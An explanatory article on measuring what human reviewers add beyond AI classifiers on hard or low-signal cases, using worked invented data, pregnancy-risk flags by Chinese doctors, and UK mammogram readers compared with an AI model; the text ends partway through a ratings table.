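# Comparing human reviewers with AI classifiers on hard or low-signal cases

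## Reviewers, classifiers and the scores used to compare them

A classifier is a model that scores how likely each case is to be positive, where "positive" means whatever its users are looking for, such as a tumour on a scan, a defendant who will reoffend, or an essay written by a language model. Users tend to act on scores close to 0 or 1. When a score is in the middle, they usually send the case to a reviewer, a person who judges it and who may or may not be an expert. This division of labour is called deferral.

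Reviewers take time and money, so it is reasonable to ask what they add. This is hard to measure, partly because the cases that reach them are often ones on which people make mistakes too. The classifier gives each case a number, while the reviewer usually gives a yes, a no or a category, so their outputs are not directly comparable. Both must also be scored against a reference label, the answer treated as correct. That label may be a later outcome, such as a biopsy result, or a more careful judgement by other people, who may themselves disagree.

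### What "did the reviewer help?" can mean

Suppose a clinic sends its uncertain scans to a radiologist, and a manager asks whether she helps. The manager could be asking any of three questions, which are easy to confuse and can have different answers. The first is whether the radiologist or the classifier judges better alone. To find out, the clinic gives both the same scans, hides each one's answers from the other, and marks both against the reference labels. The second is whether the radiologist knows something that the classifier's score does not contain, perhaps because she has spoken to the patient. The third is whether the clinic makes better decisions by sending her these scans than by relying on the classifier.

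*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show that a reviewer can be less accurate than a classifier and still have information the classifier lacks. The outcome is Y = X + U + noise. An algorithm sees only X, and its best guess is X itself. An expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs, which she adds together with some noise of her own. For some natural distributions of X and U, her guesses are much less accurate than the algorithm's, and they remain less accurate even after the best linear rescaling. But when two cases have the same X, and U is above zero in one and below zero in the other, any algorithm that sees only X must give both the same guess. The expert tends to guess higher for the case with the higher U, where the outcome also tends to be higher.

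A second expert, who looks only at the sign of X and adds noise, may also be less accurate than the algorithm, but he adds no information to it. A comparison of accuracy can therefore rank both experts below the algorithm even though only the second is redundant.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn the distinction into arithmetic. The value of a signal, in their definition, is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss of a decision-maker who uses it as well as possible, compared with the best decision she could make without it. Write v(C) for the value of the classifier's score, v(R) for the value of the reviewer's judgement and v(C, R) for the value of having both. What the reviewer adds to the score is then

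v(R | C) = v(C, R) − v(C).

(Amin and colleagues ask what an AI adds to a person, so they write it the other way round, but the subtraction is the same.) This quantity can be close to zero for an excellent reviewer if she reads the same evidence as the classifier and reaches the same conclusions. It can also be larger than v(R). For example, suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and treatment makes sense only above a 50% chance of disease. If only the classifier or only the reviewer finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 12, the chance rises to about 11% and nobody treats. If both independently find evidence of that strength, the chance rises to about 59% and treatment makes sense, even though neither signal alone had any value for the decision.

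Whether the clinic gains from consulting a reviewer depends on how it uses her answer. In the simplest form of deferral, her answer replaces the classifier's, and the information in the score is lost. The clinic then gains only if she judges the scans sent to her better than the classifier does. Her extra knowledge doesn't help if her other mistakes cancel it out. Her ability on the easy scans doesn't matter, because she never sees them. If the clinic instead combines her judgement with the score, the pair may do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Alur and colleagues describe extra information in the reviewer's judgement as necessary for this. It isn't sufficient, because the clinic must also combine the judgement and the score competently.

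People often combine their own judgement with a classifier's score badly. Amin and colleagues express the realised benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, and the misuse they study is double-counting. Suppose 40% of cases are positive, and a reviewer has raised her estimate for one case to 60% because of a feature that the classifier also uses. She then sees the classifier's score of 0.6. Her estimate should stay at 60%, but if she treats the score as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by the same factor again and arrives at 77%.

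In their model, a person who always double-counts the evidence she shares with an AI still gains from its advice when the two draw on mostly separate evidence. When they share a fair amount, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger AI makes up for the double-counting. When they share nearly all of it, the best arrangement is always for one of them to decide alone: the person while the AI is weak, and the AI once it is strong. At any level of overlap, the AI eventually makes every decision in the model, because it improves while the person never learns to use it better. I would not rely on that last result, because it is close to an assumption.

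Evidence from practice is consistent with the double-counting argument. Byun and Wilder (2026) write in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that human decision-makers routinely fail to realise complementary gains even when the model provides a useful signal. In their analysis, the decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that one tends to guess too high where the other guesses too low. To learn how the errors are correlated, an organisation needs both judgements on the same cases, with the reviewer's made before she saw the score.

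### Kinds of hard case

People call a case "hard" for different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

In a low-signal case, the available information barely moves the probability of a positive away from the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. If 5% of scans show a tumour and the classifier gives a scan a probability of 0.06, it has extracted almost no information from that scan. A reviewer who looks at the same image is unlikely to get much more from it, but she can help if she has other information, such as the patient's history.

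A borderline case is one whose score lies near the threshold, the lowest score at which the classifier calls a case positive. A little more evidence can change the decision in such a case. The term also covers cases whose correct label experts dispute. Borderline cases are not always low in signal. If the base rate is one in twenty and the threshold is 0.5, a scan that scores 0.5 is borderline, but the evidence in it is strong because it has raised the odds from 1:19 to 1:1.

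In other cases, the classifier is often wrong even though it is confident. Suppose it gives 0.95 to scans from a new machine, and half of those patients turn out to be healthy. A rule that sends only cases with middling scores to a reviewer will never send these scans. The clinic will find the errors only if it checks a sample of the cases on which the classifier was confident.

A classifier's middling score alone does not show how well a human reviewer could judge the case. Perhaps nobody could know the answer, or the classifier may be missing something that a person in the room would notice at once.

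### One hundred invented cases

An invented data set illustrates the measures. It has 100 borderline cases, 40 of them positive, and the classifier gives only three different scores.

| Score | Cases | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The 40 cases in the middle row have the lowest possible signal because their score equals the base rate of the set.

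To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = flagged positives ÷ all positives

false positive rate = flagged negatives ÷ all negatives

With the threshold at 0.6, the classifier flags the top row. It catches 18 of the 40 positives, a true positive rate of 0.45, and wrongly flags 12 of the 60 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.20. With the threshold at 0.4, it flags the top two rows, and the rates rise to 34/40 = 0.85 and 36/60 = 0.60. Each pair of rates is an operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also causes more false alarms.

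The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve connects all the operating points a classifier can reach as its threshold changes. With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, the curve here starts at (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, passes through (0.20, 0.45) and (0.60, 0.85), and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

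The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The hundred cases contain 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. Each of the 18 positives at 0.6 scores above 48 negatives, which gives 864 pairs. Each of the 16 positives at 0.4 scores above the 24 negatives at 0.2, which gives another 384. The other 744 pairs that count are ties, worth 372. The AUC is (864 + 384 + 372) ÷ 2,400 = 0.675. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

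AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The invented set was built to be perfectly calibrated, so 60% of the cases scored 0.6 are positive, as are 40% of those scored 0.4 and 20% of those scored 0.2. In real data, chance could easily move the share of positives in a group of 30 by ten percentage points, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier.

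### The Brier score and skill

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the case was positive and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better. In the top row of the table, 18 positives each contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and 12 negatives each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 7.2. The middle row gives 9.6 and the bottom row 4.8. The three rows sum to 21.6, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.216.

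That number means little without something to set it against. The natural reference is a forecaster who states the base rate every time. As Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, sets out, this forecaster's Brier score is the base rate minus its square, here 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the reference:

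Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the reference)

The classifier's skill score is 1 − 0.216/0.24 = 0.10, and any score above zero is better than the reference. If the loss is squared error, the difference 0.24 − 0.216 = 0.024 is also the value of the classifier's information, as Amin and colleagues define it.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to score weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to game it. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the size of modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 he would have scored by stating a 30% chance of rain every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody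 but himself". A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he actually believes.

AUC and the Brier score can disagree sharply about the same classifier. Halve every score in the invented set, to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The order of the cases has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.675. But the probabilities are now much too low, the Brier score rises to 0.262, and the skill score drops to −0.09. Anyone who took the new numbers at face value would do better to ignore them and state the base rate. The opposite failure is a classifier that gives all hundred cases 0.4. Its calibration is perfect, and it is useless for telling one case from another. (Meteorologists split the Brier score into components that keep these two failings apart, which becomes useful with severe-weather forecasts.)

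### The reviewer's single point

A reviewer looks at the same hundred cases and flags 35, of which 22 are positive. Her true positive rate is 22/40 = 0.55, and her false positive rate is 13/60, or about 0.217.

A reviewer who answers only yes or no has no threshold for an analyst to move, so she has a single operating point, while the classifier has a curve. Her calibration can't be checked because she stated no probabilities, and a Brier score would have to treat each yes as a claim of certainty, which she may not have meant. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) describe the common practice of plotting the reviewer as a point on the same chart as the classifier's ROC curve and checking which side of the curve the point falls on.

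### Why accuracy misleads

Counting correct answers can mislead when the event is rare, though it is simpler and many people do it. J. P. Finley forecast tornadoes in the United States in the 1880s. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history page from the US weather and oceans agency, he issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, and claimed to be right 95.6 to 98.6% of the time. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had said "no tornadoes" every time.

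Finley did have some ability to pick out dangerous days, but his accuracy score hid it because most days were uneventful. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, calculates other measures for the same forecasts. His true positive rate exceeded his false positive rate by 52 percentage points, and his accuracy was a 36% improvement on random chance. Someone who always says "no" scores zero on the first measure, because he never predicts a tornado.

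The same thing happens in the invented set, even though positives are not rare there. Flagging nothing is 60% accurate, and the classifier with its threshold at 0.6 is 66% accurate. With the threshold at 0.4, the classifier catches 34 of the 40 positives but is 58% accurate, which is lower than flagging nothing.

Whether 58% is a bad result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally harmful, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Suppose a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold of 0.6 produces 12 false alarms and 22 misses, for a total harm of 12 + 66 = 78. The threshold of 0.4 produces 36 false alarms and 6 misses, for a total of 36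 + 18 = 54. Flagging everything would give a total of 60, and flagging nothing 120. The 0.4 threshold, which looked worse than flagging nothing when judged by accuracy, therefore does the least harm of the four options.

Often nobody knows the cost ratio in advance, or different users have different ones. The Brier score has an advantage here because it amounts to an average over all cost ratios. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the user sets the threshold at c. Averaged over every c from 0 to 1, the cost per case for the invented set is 0.108, exactly half the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues state the identity without the factor of two, but their definition of the costs requires it.) They accept the objection that the average includes cost ratios no doctor would consider, and propose a version of the score that covers only a plausible range.

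AUC suits decisions in which a limited number of places, such as intensive-care beds, go to the highest-scoring cases and the number of places can change. Researchers do not always choose their measures to suit the decision. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, a general machine-learning conference and one on fairness, with a share above 50%. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

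### Why scores fall on hard cases

Deferral creates a further problem, because it changes which cases the comparison covers. Suppose the hundred invented cases came out of a batch of 1,000. Of the other 900, the classifier gave 0.95 to 300, of which 285 were positive, and 0.05 to 600, of which 30 were positive. It is perfectly calibrated throughout. With the threshold at 0.5, its results look like this:

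| Measure | Whole batch of 1,000 | The 100 deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.675 |
| Brier score | 0.064 | 0.216 |
| Brier skill score | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The classifier is the same across the columns, and the deferred cases are the ones it could not separate. If its scores are the true probabilities, 66% is the highest accuracy any human or machine can expect on those hundred cases without further information.

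A low skill score on hard cases may mean that the forecaster is poor, or that even a perfect forecaster could do little better than the base rate. Hoessly illustrates this with perfect forecasters, who state each case's true probability. On a case with true probability q, such a forecaster's expected Brier score is q − q². For q = 0.5 that is 0.25, the same as for someone who gives every case a probability of 0.5. Perfect forecasters beat the base rate only to the extent that the true probabilities differ from case to case. Hoessly simulated two populations in which half the cases are positive on average. Where the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts beat the base rate by a median of 0.083, a skill of about a third. Where they clustered around one half, the margin was 0.022, a skill of about 9%.

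In small samples, a margin that thin can disappear by chance. Hoessly simulated samples of 300 cases with true probabilities spread between 0.3 and 0.7, and forecasts that gave each case's true probability still scored worse than the base rate in about 3% of the samples. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers whose guide to these measures is a standard reference, warns that the Brier skill score is unstable on small data sets and that pooling unlike cases can make skill look higher than it is. A forecaster may earn most of a pooled score by telling the easy groups apart, while doing little to distinguish the cases within each group.

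Brier scores from different sets of cases are not comparable either. In another of Hoessly's simulations, an osteoporosis model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a smoking model with exactly correct risks had 0.168. The flawed model scored better because osteoporosis was rare in the data and smoking was not. Comparing a reviewer's results on deferred cases with a classifier's published results on all cases is misleading in the same way. In the invented batch, a reviewer who got 75 of the hundred deferred cases right would look much worse than a classifier with 92% accuracy, although the classifier got only 66 of those hundred right.

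## Doctors' risk flags and a weak prediction model for pregnancy outcomes

Comparing individual reviewers with a classifier requires many cases from each reviewer. China's National Free Prepregnancy Checkups project, a public health programme, has such records. Since 2010, it has offered examinations in 31 provinces to couples who plan to conceive. A doctor studies the results and notes whether the wife, the husband or both are at high risk. The programme later records whether the birth was normal or abnormal, which can serve as the reference label.

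In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) used these records to find out which doctors a classifier could replace. After dropping duplicates and incomplete records, they had data on 1,137,010 couples and 28,716 doctors, with 168 facts about each couple, including age, test results and medical history. About 5.4% of the couples had an abnormal birth. They counted any note of high risk as a flag.

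The doctors' flags said little about which couples would have an abnormal birth. The doctors flagged 28.4% of the couples who did and 23.8% of those who didn't, so about 6.4% of flagged couples had an abnormal birth, barely more than the base rate. The flags were 73.6% accurate, whereas flagging nobody would have been almost 95% accurate.

The classifier was also weak, with an AUC of 0.685, close to the 0.675 of the classifier in the invented set. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Feng and colleagues restricted the comparison to the 584 doctors who had seen at least 300 couples each. They used 70% of these doctors' cases to build the classifier and judge the doctors, and kept the other 30% for testing.

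Some of these doctors flagged almost every couple, while others flagged hardly any. Their false positive rates had a mean of 0.236 and a standard deviation of 0.230.

The birth outcome is an imperfect reference label because a doctor's flag may change it. If she flags a couple and treatment then prevents an abnormal birth, her correct warning counts as a false alarm. A classifier trained on the same outcomes learns to treat such couples as low risk, so the comparison would tend to favour it.

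### What a point above or below the curve shows

At the invented reviewer's false positive rate of about 0.217, the classifier's curve reaches a true positive rate of only 0.467. Hers is 0.55, so her point lies above the curve. (The classifier can reach the straight lines between its operating points by flagging some of the cases with a tied score at random.)

If a reviewer's point lies below the curve, some of the classifier's thresholds give points above and to the left of hers. At those thresholds, the classifier catches more positives and raises fewer false alarms than she does, so it is better however the two kinds of error are weighted. At other thresholds, it does better on one rate and worse on the other, and the choice between classifier and reviewer depends on the weights.

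A point above the curve can show that the reviewer has information the classifier lacks. If the classifier ranks cases as well as its data allow, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no rule based on the same data can lie above its curve, so a reviewer whose point does must be using other information. If the classifier is badly built, she may only be making better use of the same data. Neither a point below the curve nor low accuracy shows that she has no information to add.

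These interpretations depend on how doctors decide which couples to flag. Feng and colleagues assume that each doctor estimates every couple's risk and flags those above her threshold. Her estimates may be wrong, and may draw on information the classifier doesn't have. Thresholds may differ between doctors, for instance because some worry more about lawsuits, but each doctor must apply the same one to all her patients. Feng and colleagues also assume that the classifier's curve is known exactly and that doctors don't improve during the study. These assumptions are easier to accept, since the curve is based on far more cases than any one doctor saw, and doctors usually didn't learn how the pregnancies ended.

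Without the fixed threshold, a perfectly informed doctor can end up anywhere on the chart. In one of their examples, risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the doctor knows each patient's risk exactly. She flags everyone whose risk is below a quarter and nobody whose risk is above three quarters, and in between she raises her threshold steeply as the risk rises. The result is that she flags exactly the patients with a risk below one half. Her true positive rate is 1/4 and her false positive rate is 3/4, which is much worse than guessing. (Feng and colleagues print 1/8 and 3/8, having left out the division by the base rate.)

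No real doctor behaves like this, but milder versions are plausible. A doctor might flag a fairly small risk if the condition she fears is severe. Feng and colleagues looked for such behaviour by testing whether the doctors who flagged most had riskier patients, and found no strong evidence that they did. That test compares doctors with one another, so it can't rule out that a single doctor changes her threshold for flagging from patient to patient.

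### The averaging error and other shortcuts

Many studies compare a classifier with the average of several reviewers, which can make good reviewers look bad. Suppose two doctors judge the hundred invented cases from the classifier's scores alone. One flags the cases that score 0.6, which gives her a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.45. The other flags everyone, so both his rates are 1. Both doctors' rates fall on the classifier's curve. The doctors use the same information and differ only in how much they mind a miss compared with a false alarm.

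The two doctors' average false positive rate is 0.60, and their average true positive rate is 0.725. At the same false positive rate, the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.85. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the classifier finds many more positives than a typical doctor, although neither doctor is less informed than the classifier.

This happens because the curve bulges upwards, so a straight line between two points on it passes underneath (an instance of Jensen's inequality). The gap grows as reviewers' thresholds move further apart. Even if every doctor's point is above the classifier's curve, their average can be below it. Some doctors in the checkup data flagged nearly everyone and others almost no one, so the pooled rates are a poor guide to what individual doctors know.

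The mistake is common. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI reported naive averages or figures derived from them. They also reanalysed a well-known study in which 22 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. The dermatologists' average fell below the AI model's curve, but only 4 of the 22 did worse than that average. Instead of averaging, they fitted a smooth curve through the dermatologists' points, using a standard method for combining studies of diagnostic tests. The area under this curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model.

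This doesn't prove that the dermatologists were better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the data points off a published chart by eye. The area under the curve they fitted also includes regions where few or no dermatologists operated, and the result there depends on the shape of curve they chose.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, criticise averaging and two other practices:

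- Some researchers join the best reviewers' points into a curve, add the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and calculate its area. Reviewers tend to cluster in the region where their work requires them to operate. Elsewhere the curve is just a straight line to a corner, so the area understates what they could do.
- Others fix the classifier's true positive rate at a value such as 0.90, or do the same with its false positive rate, and compare it with reviewers at that level. Merry and colleagues consider this the best of the three practices because it compares points with points. But the researchers choose where to compare, and they usually check only one or two places.

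Their remedy is a table that shows which reviewer or classifier is cheapest under each combination of error costs and base rate.

### Expected cost

To build such a table, we need the expected cost of an operating point. Let p be the base rate. A share 1 − p of cases are negative, and the reviewer or classifier wrongly flags a fraction FPR of them. A share p are positive, and a fraction 1 − TPR of those are missed. Multiplying each kind of error by its cost gives

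expected cost per case = (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss.

If a false alarm and a miss each count as 1, the invented reviewer averages 0.6 × 0.217 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.31 errors per case. That matches a direct count of 13 false alarms and 18 misses in a hundred cases. The classifier makes at least 34 errors, even at its best threshold of 0.6, so the reviewer does better when both kinds of error count equally.

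If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer's total rises to 13 + 54 = 67. She now does worse than the classifier with its threshold at 0.4, which totals 54, and worse than flagging everything, which totals 60, even though her knowledge of the cases hasn't changed.

The formula also shows when a change of threshold is worthwhile. Accepting a few more false alarms pays off if the true positive rate rises by more than the false positive rate multiplied by

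((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

On the chart, this number is the slope of a line of constant expected loss. In the invented set, it is 1.5 when both errors are equally bad and 0.5 when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The classifier's curve has a slope of 1 between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, so lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the expected loss only when a miss is three times as bad.

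Repeating the comparison for every cost ratio gives this table for the invented set:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.59 | Flag nobody |
| 0.59 to 1.92 | Reviewer |
| 1.92 to 4 | Classifier with its threshold at 0.4 |
| Above 4 | Flag everybody |

The classifier's threshold of 0.6 never gives the lowest expected loss once the reviewer is available. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the same geometry to compare classifiers when nobody can state the base rate or the harm of each kind of error precisely. They draw the outer boundary around all the available operating points and can drop anything beneath it, because some point on the boundary always has an expected loss at least as low.

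Merry and colleagues make an easy mistake with the base rate. They multiply the cost ratio by positives over negatives instead of negatives over positives, which changes the best classifier in their own example. The example is hypothetical screening for diabetic eye disease, with 17.7% of patients affected and equal costs for both errors. They choose Model A and suggest an operating point with a true positive rate of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.40, which would produce about 342 errors per 1,000 patients. Another point in their table, at 0.75 and 0.08, would produce about 110. With the correct slope of 0.823/0.177 = 4.65, Model B is the better choice in their table.

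They also conclude that a human specialist should examine the patients who screen positive. The corrected slope favours Model B for that step too. I'd be cautious about either answer, because the rates came from the whole population, and the patients who screen positive are likely to be a harder mix of cases.

Expected cost is also of limited use for judging a reviewer with only one operating point. The figure of 67 assumes that she would still flag the same cases after learning that misses count three times as much. She would probably flag more, but a single point doesn't show how many of the extra flags would be correct. To find out, the clinic could ask her to judge a new set of cases under the new instructions. It could also ask her to rate her suspicion on a scale, as mammogram readers do, which would give a curve instead of a single point.

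### How many cases a point needs

The invented reviewer's true positive rate rests on only 40 positives. Its standard error is

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives) = √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079.

A 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.70. Her false positive rate rests on 60 negatives and has a standard error of 0.053.

Her point is 0.083 above the curve. The standard error of that gap is about 0.095, allowing for the uncertainty in both her rates but treating the curve as exact. If her true point were on the curve, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. With the same rates, the gap would reach two standard errors only with about 500 cases. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the classifier's curve comes from the same hundred cases and is uncertain too. The ranges in the cost table above are equally uncertain, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge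 that their method doesn't yet deal with this.

Even in a large data set, estimates for individual doctors can be imprecise if abnormal births are rare. Half the doctors in the checkup study had about 400 couples or fewer in the part of the data used to judge them. At a base rate of about 5%, 400 couples include about 20 abnormal births. A true positive rate of 0.23 would then have a standard error of about 0.09.

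Studies that draw conclusions about doctors in general also need enough doctors. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed a study that compared an AI model with four radiologists, used about 60 cases of pneumonia, and reported that the model was significantly better. Their reanalysis allowed for variation between radiologists and estimated an area under the curve of 0.73 for the radiologists, with the model's 0.77 well inside the 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.83.

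### Replacing the doctors

Feng and colleagues built this uncertainty into their rule for replacing doctors. For each doctor, they counted flagged and unflagged couples with normal and abnormal births. They used a Bayesian calculation on these four counts to get a range of plausible values for her true rates, then drew many pairs of rates from that range. For each point on the classifier's curve, they calculated the share of pairs that the point matched or beat on both rates, and they chose the point with the largest share. If that share was 95% or more, the classifier took over her cases, using the threshold at that point.

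By this test, 269 of the 584 doctors (46.1%) were inferior to the classifier. The classifier replaced 175 doctors under a stricter version, which required a single point on the curve to beat the entire 95% confidence region around a doctor's rates.

On the test cases, replacing the 269 doctors changed the combined results as follows:

| | All doctors | 269 replaced | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
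|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.2264 | 0.3319 | +10.6 | +46.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.2065 | 0.1856 | −2.1 | −10.1% |

The paper's headline figures of 46.6% and 10.1% are the relative changes. The system still missed two thirds of abnormal births after the replacement.

The other 315 doctors weren't necessarily better than the classifier. Feng and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, keeping a doctor only if her point was above the curve with more than 95% probability. Only seven doctors passed, which leaves about 308 whom the data could not clearly place on either side of the curve.

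The share of doctors replaced also depends on how many patients they saw. Among the 367 doctors with at least 500 couples, the rule replaced 54.8%, because more cases make it easier to show that a doctor is worse. Feng and colleagues warn that the rule therefore favours keeping junior doctors until they have seen many patients. Differences in skill probably also matter. The rule replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals, which generally have a better reputation. The county hospital doctors also had a slightly higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate.

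The mixture of doctors and classifier did better than the doctors but stayed below the classifier's own curve, so it did not show complementarity. The combined point stayed below the curve even when the classifier replaced every doctor, because each replacement used a different threshold and pooling the results reproduced the averaging error without any human decisions.

Feng and colleagues did achieve complementarity in simulated data, where 750 of 2,000 doctors correctly used information hidden from the classifier. Keeping most of the good doctors and replacing the others put the combined result above the classifier's curve. The real data contained too few doctors above the curve for this to work.

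Feng and colleagues tried replacing individual decisions instead of whole doctors. They trained another model to predict which of a doctor's judgements were likely to be wrong, and let the classifier decide only those cases. This was not clearly better than the original rule. They also simulated doctors who were well informed about some patients and guessed about the rest. When these doctors handed over exactly the cases on which they were guessing, the results were better than when whole doctors were replaced, but when they handed over only the cases they understood, the results were worse than with no classifier.

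Whether these flags are useful depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the doctors' pooled rates, 10,000 couples with 513 abnormal births would receive 116 correct flags and about 1,960 false alarms. Using the flags is better than flagging nobody only if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than about 19 times as bad, flagging everybody is better still. After the replacement, there are 170 correct flags and about 1,760 false alarms, and the useful range widens to between about 10 and 23 times.

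## Mammogram readers and an AI model on the same test sets

Each doctor in the pregnancy records either flagged a couple or didn't, so she had a single operating point. In the United Kingdom, people who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) grade their suspicion on a five-point scale, so each reader has a curve instead of a single point. They also all take the same tests.

The test sets come from PERFORMS, a scheme that checks how well readers perform in the National Health Service's breast screening programme. Each contains the mammograms of 60 women. The sets are "enriched", meaning that the organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists pick difficult cases and include many more cancers than ordinary screening would produce.

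Chen, Taib and Darker (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, compared 552 readers (315 radiologists, 206 radiographers and 31 breast clinicians) with Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial AI model, on two of these sets. The readers made up 68% of those in the programme, according to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. The two sets contained 240 breasts: 161 normal, 70 malignant and 9 benign.

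### What the readers and the model recorded

In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), human readers rate each breast 1 (normal), 2 (benign), 3 (indeterminate), 4 (suspicious) or 5 (malignant). A rating of 3 or more means the reader would recall the woman for further tests. The model scores each suspicious feature from 0 to 100, and the highest of these is the score for the breast. The reference label comes from pathology or a normal follow-up three years later.

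Chen and colleagues first used the developer's recommended threshold for the model. They then lowered it until the model matched the average reader on one of the two rates, and compared model and reader on the other.

| | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | Rating of 3 | 90% | 24% |
| Model, as its developer recommends | 10.38 | 84% | 11% |
| Model, matched on true positives | 3.055 | 90% | 23% |
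| Model, matched on false positives | 2.905 | 91% | 24% |

(Radiologists call the true positive rate sensitivity, and report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

At the developer's threshold, the model raised significantly fewer false alarms than the readers (P = .003), but the difference in cancers found was not significant (P = .34). The AUC was 0.93 for the model and 0.88 for the readers, which was also not a significant difference (P = .15).

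These results are less precise than the number of readers suggests. The model detected 59 of 70 cancers (84%), which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 91%. The interval for its false positive rate is about 7% to 17%. Chen and colleagues designed the study to detect a 3.5-fold difference in odds. If readers miss 10% of cancers, a model with 3.5 times the odds of a miss would miss 28%. The study could therefore have overlooked a much smaller but still serious shortfall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence, but the press release quoted Chen as saying that the results strongly support the claim that AI can perform as well as human readers.

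The later study by Taib and colleagues, which Lunit funded, included 1,258 readers and ten test sets containing 1,200 breasts, 318 of them malignant. The model's AUC was 0.942, with a 95% interval of 0.927 to 0.956, and the readers' mean AUC was 0.878. This time the difference was significant. The gap was only slightly larger than before, but there were more cases. The researchers combined a z-score from each test set into an overall z-score of 2.98, which implies an average of about 0.94 per set. A single set would need 1.96 to reach significance, so one or two sets would usually be inconclusive.

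Matching the readers' true positive rate now required a higher threshold (10.5 instead of 3.055), as did matching their false positive rate (4.5 instead of 2.905). A threshold that makes a model equivalent to readers on one set of cases may not do so on another. Different equipment can also make it necessary to recalibrate the threshold. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) describes a model called Mia, which nobody had evaluated on the machines at a new site. Its performance varied there, and the vendor received a validation data set to recalibrate the threshold.

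### From ratings to a curve

To see how ratings become a curve, suppose the reviewer had rated the hundred invented cases on the mammogram scale. A rating of 3 or more counts as a yes, and her yes or no answers stay the same.

| Rating | Positive | Negative | True positive rate if she flags this rating and above | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.083 |
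| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

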